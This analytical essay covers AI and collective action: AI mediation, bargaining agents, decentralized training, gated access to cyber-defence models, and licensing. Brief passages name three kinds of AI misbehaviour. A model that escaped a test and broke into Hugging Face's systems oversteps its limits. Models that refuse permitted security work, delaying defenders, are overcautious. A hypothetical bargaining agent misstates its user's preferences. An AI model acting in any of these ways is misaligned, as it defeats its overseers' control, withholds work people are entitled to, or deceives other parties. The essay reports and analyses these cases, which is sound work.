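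Before people can act together, they have to decide what to ask for. The best-known evidence that AI can help is an experiment with the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2024.

Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question about British politics or society. A language model then drafted several statements meant to express the group's shared view. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule used those predictions to choose one. The members criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it in response.

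The experiments involved 5,734 people. Group members preferred the system's group statement 56% of the time over one that the researchers had paid a person to write. Their opinions also moved closer together afterwards, which didn't happen in groups that only exchanged opinions. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly that represented the UK population.

A 56% preference over human mediators is modest, but an AI mediator could serve thousands of groups at once. But the researchers paid people to take part, and the groups didn't have to do anything after they agreed. The experiment tested whether AI helps people find a common position, not whether they would give up time or money to pursue it.

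A consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025 came closer to ordinary politics. Nearly 8,000 residents, roughly a tenth of the city, used an online tool to post about 4,000 ideas for its future and cast more than a million votes on them. More than half of the ideas had at least 80% agreement, and AI software from Google's Jigsaw unit summarised the results. The residents took part voluntarily, so people who care about their town do participate when it is easy. But voting on an idea takes only seconds, and the local government remained free to ignore the results.

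### Agents that bargain for their users

A more ambitious proposal is to have AI agents negotiate for everyone. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that if bargaining cost nothing, people could strike deals to prevent measures that do more harm than good. The million people could each pay the firm $15 to drop a measure that would cost them $20 each. The firm would receive $15 million, which is $5 million more than the measure would have given it. No one could negotiate with a million people individually, but Séb Krier of Google DeepMind argued in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI agents could make such negotiations cheap.

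Making negotiation easier doesn't remove the incentive to free ride. An agent seeking the best deal for its user has a reason to say that the user hardly minds a harmful measure, so that others pay to stop it. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if people can hide how much they value a shared benefit and can refuse to pay for it, the chance that a group will fund it often falls towards zero as the group grows. A firm that is paid $15 million to drop one harmful measure also has a reason to propose another.

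Agents seem more promising for private bargains, such as one between two neighbours over noise, where nobody else can enjoy the benefit without paying.

The large side would have agents too. In an experiment called Project Deal, which Anthropic described in 2026, AI agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees and completed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. In comparison runs, people whose agents used a stronger model got better deals, and those with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

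A firm with many agents could also stop its opponents from organising. The $200,000 campaign would reduce the firm's expected gain by $5 million, so the firm could afford to offer each of the million people a $3 discount for not pledging. Anyone who thought their pledge was unlikely to change the outcome would be better off taking the discount. Making a million individual offers used to be impractical, but agents would make it cheap.

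The company that runs the platform where the agents meet would have even more influence. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which AI agents bought from businesses for their users. The agents so strongly favoured the first offer that speed gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A platform owner could decide whose offers arrived first. It might also learn the worst terms each user would accept, or keep people from finding out that thousands of others had the same complaint. Small actors would be safer if their agents could also meet on platforms that no party to the dispute owned.

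### How people can train a model over the internet

Small actors can overcome their disadvantage in size by pooling compute. Under the contest formula at r = 1, a thousand equal actors who pool all their compute have an even chance against a rival with a thousand times as much compute as each of them. If only a hundred pool, their chance falls to 9%.

People are tempted to free ride here too. Someone who lends their chips to train a model pays for the electricity, but if the group publishes the weights, everyone can use the model.

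Slow home internet connections also make it hard for people to train a large model together. In a data centre, each chip processes part of the training text and works out how the model's weights should change. The chips combine these changes after every step, which requires very fast connections. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

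Developers get around this by having participants communicate less often and send less data each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run at the time. Each participant kept a full copy of the 72-billion-parameter model and trained it alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes. The participant then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, each rounded to 2 bits, and carried most of what it had left out into the next round.

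This reduced the data sent in each exchange more than 146-fold. Sharing the changes took 70 seconds a round, so the chips spent about 94.5% of their time training. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 17 at a time.

The resulting model was usable but dated. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. But LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and it scored higher on several other tests.

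Although Covenant AI let anyone join, each participant needed eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz points out in *Orion-100B* that renting eight costs about $50 an hour, or $36,000 a month. Cruz works at the company Macrocosmos on a competing system that divides the model's layers among participants so that each needs only one chip. An older A100 is enough, and renting one can cost as little as $1.25 an hour.

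Dividing the layers creates a lot of traffic, because each participant must pass its results to the next for the model to process any text. Macrocosmos compressed these results 64-fold. In a test on 48 chips, it trained a 100-billion-parameter model at about 65% of the speed that Cruz would expect from chips in one place. The company stopped the run after two days to save money. All the chips were in five American data centres, so the test didn't show whether people could train a model of that size on home computers.

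### How large these runs are

By a common estimate, training takes six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. Covenant-72B used 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which gives about 5 × 10²³ operations. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI.

| Training run | Operations | Grok 4's compute as a multiple | Who supplied the chips |
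|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B (test) | 7 × 10²⁰ | about 760,000 | Macrocosmos, which rented 48 chips |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | about 8,000 | Up to 14 approved participants at a time |
| Covenant-72B | 5 × 10²³ | about 1,000 | At least 70 participants |
| Marin 535B (planned total) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | about 200 | One foundation |

Marin, a project to train models with its code, experiments and records open to the public, relied on a donor's compute rather than chips pooled over the internet. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that a gift of compute from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife made the run possible. That gift covers about five times as much training as all of Covenant's participants managed together, but a public research project that depends on it also depends on the donor's willingness to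 give again.

The largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have recently grown fivefold a year. Epoch AI calculates that the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It thinks the methods could work at frontier scale, but doubts that their developers will gather enough chips this decade. Adding participants also makes training less efficient, so 10,000 participants might need six times as much computation as a data centre to get the same result.

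Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks to gauge how much compute people might contribute. At its peak, Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, or 4% of the compute used to train Grok 4. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, six times the size of Grok 4's.

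Folding@home relied mostly on goodwill, whereas Bitcoin pays the people who run its machines. The difference fits Olson's theory that large groups need to reward individual contributors. But payment also attracts investors with warehouses full of equipment, and they may end up controlling most of a network that ordinary people started.

Decentralized training lets small actors combine their chips, but it also lets large developers combine their data centres, so it may not narrow the gap between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how one training run could use 10 gigawatts of power across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

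There is little evidence yet on whether pooling compute saves money. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* finds early results promising mainly for models with a few billion parameters, and recommends that researchers compare the full dollar cost of pooled training with that of ordinary training.

### Who controls the pool and the model

Covenant's run addressed free riding by paying participants in digital tokens. Its software tested whether each participant's changes improved the model, and whether they helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. Participants whose changes didn't help more on their assigned text received a negative score, because they might have copied somebody else's work.

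The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations without a private owner or a government in charge. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies her findings to AI. The communities that lasted usually had clear membership, rules that matched what people took to what they contributed, monitors who answered to the members, and light penalties for small offences. They also let the people affected by the rules help change them. Her cases are good evidence that groups can sometimes overcome free riding.

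Garrido-Merchán thinks compute is the hardest part of AI to manage in this way, because an owner can easily measure how much someone uses and cut them off. Covenant had effective monitoring but much less control over the rules. Its run depended on Bittensor, a blockchain network that handled the payments. In April 2026 Covenant AI left the network, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of effectively controlling the three-person group that approves upgrades. Dare also said Steeves had suspended Covenant's token payments, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026).

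Steeves replied that he couldn't suspend payments and had only sold some of his tokens, as any holder could. But The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) noted that he didn't answer the charge that he controlled upgrades. It's unclear who was right about the payments. Either way, a network with many contributors can still leave its most important decisions to a few people.

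Nobody lost access to the model in the dispute, because Covenant AI had published its weights under an open licence. A group that keeps its weights private can recover its costs more easily, but its contributors may get little say over the model. Garrido-Merchán writes that pooling compute to train a model that someone then locks up "has redistributed effort without redistributing power".

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes another design, in which participants train and run a model together without ever assembling the full weights. Outsiders could use the model only through the network, so the network could charge them and pay its contributors. But a contributor who disagreed with the group couldn't leave with a copy, and would again depend on access that others could withdraw.

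Pooling compute is probably easier for a few large institutions than for thousands of individuals. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a joint project in which three American national laboratories, Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos, used their separate supercomputers to continue training Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. The system kept restricted data at the laboratory that owned it. Because there were only three members, each could easily tell whether the others were contributing. They also share a government funder, unlike a thousand unrelated small firms.

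## Reserving the strongest security tools for selected defenders

Small actors who can't train a frontier model, even by pooling their chips, depend on the companies that can. In computer security, those companies now limit their strongest models to users whom the developer or a government has approved, a practice called gated access. Supporters say it gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get similar tools. Critics worry that a few companies and governments will decide who can be secure.

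### Who gets in

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

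Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners: Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got it. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

In June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it looked for organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

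Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access that security teams have been able to apply for since October. Anthropic considers what an organisation does, whether it can confirm the organisation's identity, how well the organisation protects its own systems, and whether somebody might divert the model or force the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. Individuals can get only the lowest level, Defense Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation that applies for the highest level, although existing Glasswing members moved up without a new review.

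OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Its Blue level covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and its Red level covers simulated attacks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5 to only a small group of approved Red customers, and planned to give the remaining Red customers access over the next few weeks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). Google also offers approved defenders a version of its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual security restrictions.

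Selected defenders get the strongest tools, while everyone else gets models that refuse much security work. The case for this arrangement rests on four assumptions: the skills used to find a flaw also help to exploit it, early users will fix software that others depend on, their head start will last long enough for them to do so, and the approval process can separate defenders from attackers.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

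The assumption about skill has good support. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also used it to write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. A defender often has to write such an attack to learn whether a flaw is dangerous, but a criminal could use the same attack to break in.

A developer can partly separate defensive from offensive use by selling a model's results without giving customers the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos 5 scans a company's code in the background and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The customer can't ask it to write an attack. But once a repair is released, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out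 which flaw the update fixed, and attack people who haven't installed it.

The security company VulnCheck doubts that the flaws are as dangerous as Anthropic suggests. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This could mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders repaired them in time.

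### How many flaws the early users have fixed

Several Glasswing partners sell software that millions of people use, so their repairs protect many outsiders. Anthropic wrote in its first progress report that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws. Outsiders can't check how many of these the partners have fixed in their own products.

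They can check more of the work on open-source software, because Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it finds there. The published counts differ a lot:

| Count | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| VulnCheck's reading of the ledger, November 2 | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

The May figures come from a copy of Anthropic's page that Openwall (2026) preserved. VulnCheck's figures are the 217 flaws that the ledger marks as fixed and 4,866 others. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had sent those 4,866 to maintainers, the people who look after each program.

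Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compares the two November counts. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while the 217 includes only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. He also points out that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, and that the ledger omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft make to their own software. For open-source software, 12% is probably the better estimate, but it is still low almost seven months after the launch.

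The backlog is also growing. From May to November, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, while maintainers fixed about 100 a month. That left 4,458 reported flaws without a fix. Maintainers would need nearly four years to fix those at the same rate, even if Anthropic reported no more.

Some of those reports don't need a fix. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but Anthropic's disclosure dashboard shows that 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went directly to maintainers without that check. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic by early November. They rejected 19 as not security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had nine left to assess. If other projects received similar reports, the real backlog would be much smaller, but their volunteers would have to spend many hours assessing the reports.

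Anthropic acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough. It says the main difficulty is now checking and repairing flaws, and many partners also use Mythos to write patches. The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled between May and November. The early users are therefore fixing some of the software others depend on, but much more slowly than the model finds new flaws.

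### Whether the head start is long enough

Open-weight models recently trailed the best public closed models by about four months. In October, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported that the credit-rating company Moody's had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. If that is how long organisations take to install an existing fix, a four-month lead leaves defenders one month to find the flaw, check it and write the fix.

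Restricting access can lengthen the lead because approved users start before the public does. Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview at least two months before Anthropic released Fable 5. Adding that to the four-month lag gives a lead of about six months, though the four-month figure comes from general benchmarks and may differ for hacking.

A simple formula shows who would benefit:

days exposed = days to find, fix and install − head start − days attackers need

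A head start protects users if they install the fix before attackers can use the flaw. Suppose selected defenders get a capable model 120 days before attackers do, and attackers then need 10 days to use a flaw. A large software company that can find a flaw, fix it and get customers to update in 90 days leaves nobody exposed. A volunteer project might need 60 days to have someone check the report, 120 days to write a fix and 90 days to get users to install it. Its users would be exposed for 140 days, because the fix would take 270 days to reach them and attackers could use the flaw after 130.

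A small firm outside the programme gets no head start on securing the code on its own website. If it needs 30 days to find and fix a flaw and gets a capable model on the same day as the attackers, it is exposed for 20 days. Each further day it waits for approval adds a day of exposure. These times are invented, but they show that gating protects shared software better than code that only one small organisation uses.

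The head start also covers only flaws that attackers can't find with the models they already have. OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that attackers can do real harm with mid-tier models. The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), disputing the common view that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

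Newer models seem to have a large advantage at turning flaws into attacks. In a July study, researchers wrote working attacks for Linux flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of the best models for this work. Researchers later using GPT-6 Cyber did so for more than five times as many flaws. So a head start probably matters more for difficult attacks than for finding ordinary flaws.

Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger of flaws rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so they show that its models often report the same flaw twice. They are little evidence of what attackers have found. VulnCheck had warned that someone else was likely to find flaws that sat unfixed, and it cites the duplicates because it suspects this is already happening.

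The length of the defenders' head start also depends on developers other than Anthropic. In June, Anthropic expected many others to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. By August, OpenAI had delayed its Astra model after finding critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI also restricts access, but the head start would end if any developer published a comparable model.

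### Telling defenders from attackers

Approving applicants is easiest when they are few and well known. Anthropic could be confident of Apple's identity, but it is much harder to judge a two-person security firm that nobody has heard of.

Suppose 10,000 organisations apply and 1% of them intend to misuse the model. If the reviewers catch 95% of these and mistakenly reject 10% of the honest ones, five attackers get access and 990 defenders are turned away. Anthropic has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the best tools. With 300,000 applicants and the same rates, 150 attackers would get access. As access widens, providers therefore have to rely more on monitoring what users do after approval. Anthropic generally keeps records of use for this purpose and can withdraw access.

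An honest user can also lose control of an account. Anthropic gives users at the lowest level until December 15 to adopt a login method that resists phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into revealing a password. Some applicants both defend and attack. An intelligence agency, for example, may protect its own country's networks and break into another's.

Checking customers does not prevent accidents inside the AI companies. In July, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for that test.

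### Who stays exposed

Small companies can still use Anthropic's public models to look for flaws in their own code, and customers on its Enterprise plans can order scans by Mythos 5. But the public models may refuse to analyse malicious software or test whether an attack works. Axios reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates with models from all the leading AI companies.

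Cost also keeps out some defenders. Anthropic charged $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out, more than eight times what Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.

Volunteer maintainers can apply for Defense Access if they pay for a subscription. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) also announces free, regular scans for their projects. The curl reports suggest that many volunteers need help checking and fixing flaws more than they need another model to find them. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security may pay for some of that help, but it consists of Claude credits, and the work also takes people's time.

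Small states may have the weakest claim to early access. Fewer than 20 countries have 100 million people, so an attack on every government computer in Iceland or Uruguay would do far less harm than Anthropic estimated for most organisations in the June group. Small states will still benefit when Microsoft fixes Windows, but nobody else is likely to check the software that runs their tax offices. To get the highest level of access, they would need a review involving the United States, and the June shutdown showed that even approved users can lose Mythos when the US government objects.

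Approved security companies can also gain an advantage over their competitors. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists Cisco and CrowdStrike among the companies using its security models in their products. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI security will reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the previous year's, so an early start could be worth a lot.

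A new competitor can't easily catch up. In August Anthropic said it was working with its partners to build Mythos 5 into their products. Its October rules let newcomers apply to use the model on a customer's behalf, but not yet to sell a product that customers operate themselves. A start-up with a better idea for a scanner would have to wait, while Anthropic sells its own Mythos scanner. Anthropic may have good safety reasons for the delay, but its partners still benefit from it.

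Many hospitals, schools and water utilities will depend on these vendors. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* explains that OpenAI plans to reach these institutions through companies that manage security for others, because they often can't run such models themselves. This extends protection to those without the tool. It also makes the security companies attractive targets, since an attacker who breaks into one may be able to reach all its customers.

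### Whether wide access favours defenders

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that AI companies should stop restricting closed models and instead offer them widely, watch for abuse and respond to it quickly. He says defenders outnumber attackers, own far more chips, and control the software under attack, so they can test it before release. Attackers already have open-weight models that are only months behind closed ones, and can remove their safety training. They also tend to avoid closed models, where the provider might notice them. Saxe concludes that restrictions on closed models mostly burden defenders.

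He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help some attackers, but thinks it would be more dangerous for much of the democratic world to run its computers with models that China indirectly controls.

Saxe is right that testing before release helps defenders, at least against flaws that are easy to find. His point about numbers is weaker, because an attacker can look for the one organisation that hasn't installed an update, and a bank's spare chips don't help a volunteer who has no time to read reports. Saxe wrote in July that AI had not yet greatly changed the pattern of attacks. By November, Shao's article described growing alarm about AI-driven attacks, so Saxe's claim may no longer hold.

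*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), from Cisco's security research group, Talos, makes a more practical complaint about model refusals that slowed Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. The company's usual cloud model refused to help analyse the attack, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which delayed its response. Hugging Face could switch quickly because its business is hosting open models. Bianco thinks most organisations could not, and recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a fallback ready.

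Cisco sells security products, so it profits when companies worry about their defences. But its complaint is more persuasive because it belongs to both Glasswing and OpenAI's network, and so benefits from being an approved user. Advance approval might have solved Hugging Face's problem, but Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, which is too slow for someone already under attack.

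OpenAI has presented itself as more open than Anthropic. In April it published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan for "democratizing AI-powered cyber defense", which Help Net Security contrasted with Anthropic's tighter control. In practice, the companies' policies have become more similar. OpenAI also reserves its strongest security models for approved customers, and Anthropic has widened access several times.

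Amodei denies that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp*). The same release could help a large software company that repairs its code in weeks and hurt the users of a volunteer project that takes most of a year. The patching figures so far seem to support him, but they also undermine the case for a long period of gating, because maintainers have been too busy to use much of the time it gave them.

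Amodei and Saxe disagree less about closed models than about open ones, which nobody can monitor or withdraw after publication. A company could therefore give many more defenders monitored access to a closed model without the risks of publishing it.

### When a head start becomes a monopoly

Gated access to the strongest security tools could turn from a temporary head start that also benefits outsiders into a monopoly on security if it had no end date, gave rejected applicants no appeal, and left outsiders no way to benefit from the fixes. A few organisations would then permanently control who can defend themselves well, and everyone else would have to buy protection from them or go without.

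Anthropic says it wants to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone once it has strong enough safeguards, but it hasn't set a date. Even if it did, a series of temporary head starts could add up to a permanent one. OpenAI released four security models between April and November. If the public gets each one four months after approved users do, the approved users will always be four months ahead. This lead matters most for software that changes often, because new flaws keep appearing.

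Anthropic's rules on appeal are weak because they describe no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic lists reasons why it might reject an applicant and says it may "review, narrow, or withdraw" access after approving someone. A rejected firm can try OpenAI or Google, which gives it some protection as long as the three companies decide separately. It would have less protection if they all followed the same government's advice, or if the law required a licence.

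Outsiders benefit from the fixes, which is the main reason the present system is not a monopoly. Anyone who updates Linux or Firefox gets the repairs free, even if Anthropic or OpenAI would not approve them as a customer. The benefit is smaller when a cloud company uses a gated model to secure its private systems. Its customers become safer, but its competitors learn nothing, and the company can advertise its better security to win customers from them.

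Developers could reduce the danger by letting an outside body hear appeals and requiring approved users to report flaws they find in shared software. They could also open access to a capability once an open-weight model has it, because attackers could then get it without approval and the restriction would mostly delay honest users. An independent tester would have to decide when an open-weight model has caught up, since a company that sells restricted access has an incentive to conclude that its own model is still ahead.

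## Licensing and the protection of established firms

A firm that is refused access to one company's AI tools can try another company, but if the law required a licence to use such tools, an unlicensed firm would have no legal alternative. However, a law can be fairer than a company's policy, because everyone can read the law's conditions and a court can overrule the officials who apply it.

Licensing could entrench established firms, giving them a lasting advantage over newcomers, whether or not anyone intended it. Compliance often has a fixed cost, which is harder for small firms to bear. If officials have discretion over who qualifies, well-connected firms may do better than equally careful firms without connections. Regulated companies can also influence the regulator, which often relies on them for technical knowledge and sometimes for staff.

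### One fixed cost and two firms

If a rule required every AI developer to spend $2 million a year on audits, reports and legal advice, the expense would equal 20% of revenue for a developer with $10 million in revenue and 0.02% for one with $10 billion. If both normally keep a fifth of their revenue as profit, complying would take the smaller firm's entire profit and a thousandth of the larger firm's.

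The large firm might even profit from the rule. If the small firm closes and its customers move to the large one, the large firm earns another $2 million in profit, which pays for its own compliance. If two such competitors close, it makes $2 million more than it did before the rule.

Legislators can avoid much of this by making the cost depend on size. A fee of 0.1% of revenue would cost the small firm $10,000 and the large one $10 million. The cost of audits and legal advice is harder to scale down, since a small developer may need a lawyer for nearly as many hours as a large one to understand the rule.

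### Website vendors after the GDPR

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), provides some of the best evidence on how a costly rule affects competition. Authorities began enforcing it on May 25, 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the GDPR's effect on web technology vendors, which supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media buttons.

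When someone opens a web page, their browser also contacts these vendors' servers, so an outsider can see which vendors a site uses. The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites in 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded every vendor they found.

One week after enforcement began, the average site had dropped about two of its 14.5 vendors. Small vendors lost the most. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of the vendors' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 5,000 for two equal firms. This index rose 17% for the whole market, from 146 to 171, and 25% for advertising vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Excluding Google and Facebook, the index fell by 6%.

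Most of the effect disappeared within months. By the end of 2018, sites were using as many vendors as before, and overall concentration was only 0.6% above its earlier level. Advertising, which regulators had criticised most, was still 6.3% more concentrated.

The short-run result is more reliable, because three-quarters of the drop in vendor use came within two days of the deadline and it is hard to think of another cause. The later recovery has several possible explanations. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have decided the risk was small. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6% a year, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. They counted the websites each vendor served, so they couldn't tell whether prices rose.

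The study also suggests that a law can entrench large firms by changing which vendors customers choose, an effect the $2 million example leaves out. The websites chose which vendors to drop, and may have kept large ones because they thought those vendors were more likely to comply with the law or simply had better products. Users' choices seem to have mattered little, since concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without software for requesting consent. A small AI developer could likewise lose customers under a new law even if compliance cost it nothing. For example, a hospital that fears being sued over an AI model's mistake may prefer to buy from a company it has heard of.

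### Export rules for encryption

In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon. A company needed a government licence to export it, and officials readily approved only products with short keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The usual limit for exported software was 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Browser makers therefore offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and sent a 40-bit version abroad.

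The government wanted to keep reading foreign communications, which is the main work of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the police feared that criminals would adopt strong encryption. But 40-bit keys soon gave little protection against anyone. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

Officials had wide discretion and used it to reward cooperation. The maker of Lotus Notes, an office program, got permission to export 64-bit keys after agreeing to give the NSA a way to read 24 of the bits, so the agency had only 40 left to guess. From 1997, companies could export 56-bit keys if they promised to develop products that let the authorities recover keys. Ordinary export browsers could use full-strength encryption with foreign banks whose websites had a special certificate, and the US government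 controlled who could get one. Someone using the same browser to write to a human rights group had only weak encryption.

The rules burdened small actors in other ways. A large software company could maintain two versions of its product and pay lawyers to deal with the licensing office. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, had to sue the government. But the rules also helped foreign sellers compete with large American companies, because foreign sellers could offer strong encryption to customers outside the United States while American companies could not.

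That competition was one reason the rules ended. Encryption software was also easy to copy, and people had exported the source code of one program, PGP, as a printed book. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein on free-speech grounds, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Before the rehearing, in January 2000, the government allowed companies to export consumer products with keys of any length after a single review. It also removed most restrictions on published source code.

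### FREAK and Logjam

After the rules ended, many web servers continued to support the weak encryption so that old browsers could connect, and few people remembered that it was there. In March 2015, researchers at the French institute INRIA, Microsoft Research and elsewhere announced FREAK, an attack that exploited this support.

To carry out the attack, an attacker has to control part of the connection between a browser and a website, for example on a public wireless network. The browser asks for normal encryption, and the attacker changes the request to ask for the old export version. The server replies with a 512-bit RSA key, which is much easier to break than a 512-bit key of the kind described above. Browsers should reject this reply, but a bug made Apple's Safari, Android's browser and others accept it. The attacker could then break the key with about $100 of rented computing time.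 Many servers kept using the same key until someone restarted them, so breaking it once could expose many visitors.

More than a third of the encrypted websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable, including the NSA's own public site.

Two months later, another group including some of the same researchers announced Logjam, an attack on a different method of agreeing on a key, Diffie-Hellman. It exploited a flaw in the web's encryption standard itself, so even a correctly written browser was at risk. About 8% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations for that number, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute.

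A rule meant to weaken foreigners' security therefore also exposed Americans, 15 years after the government largely abandoned it. This is good evidence against weakening a defensive tool that everyone shares. It applies less directly to AI models that find security flaws, because those models can also write attacks, while strong encryption in a browser can't be used to break into other systems. Encryption also runs on any cheap computer, so once the rules ended, small actors could use it as effectively as large ones.

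### The NSA's request about AI cryptography

The NSA is now trying to control a different kind of cryptographic work. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

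Two days earlier, *The New York Times* had reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause such research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a reprinted Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google had paused as well. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) confirms the request but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause, but it says that the companies have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and consulted the government about what to disclose and when.

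The sources told Reuters that the NSA is also considering permanent rules. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see important findings first. The rules would also limit customers' ability to look for weaknesses in encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they already limit this. It isn't known whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

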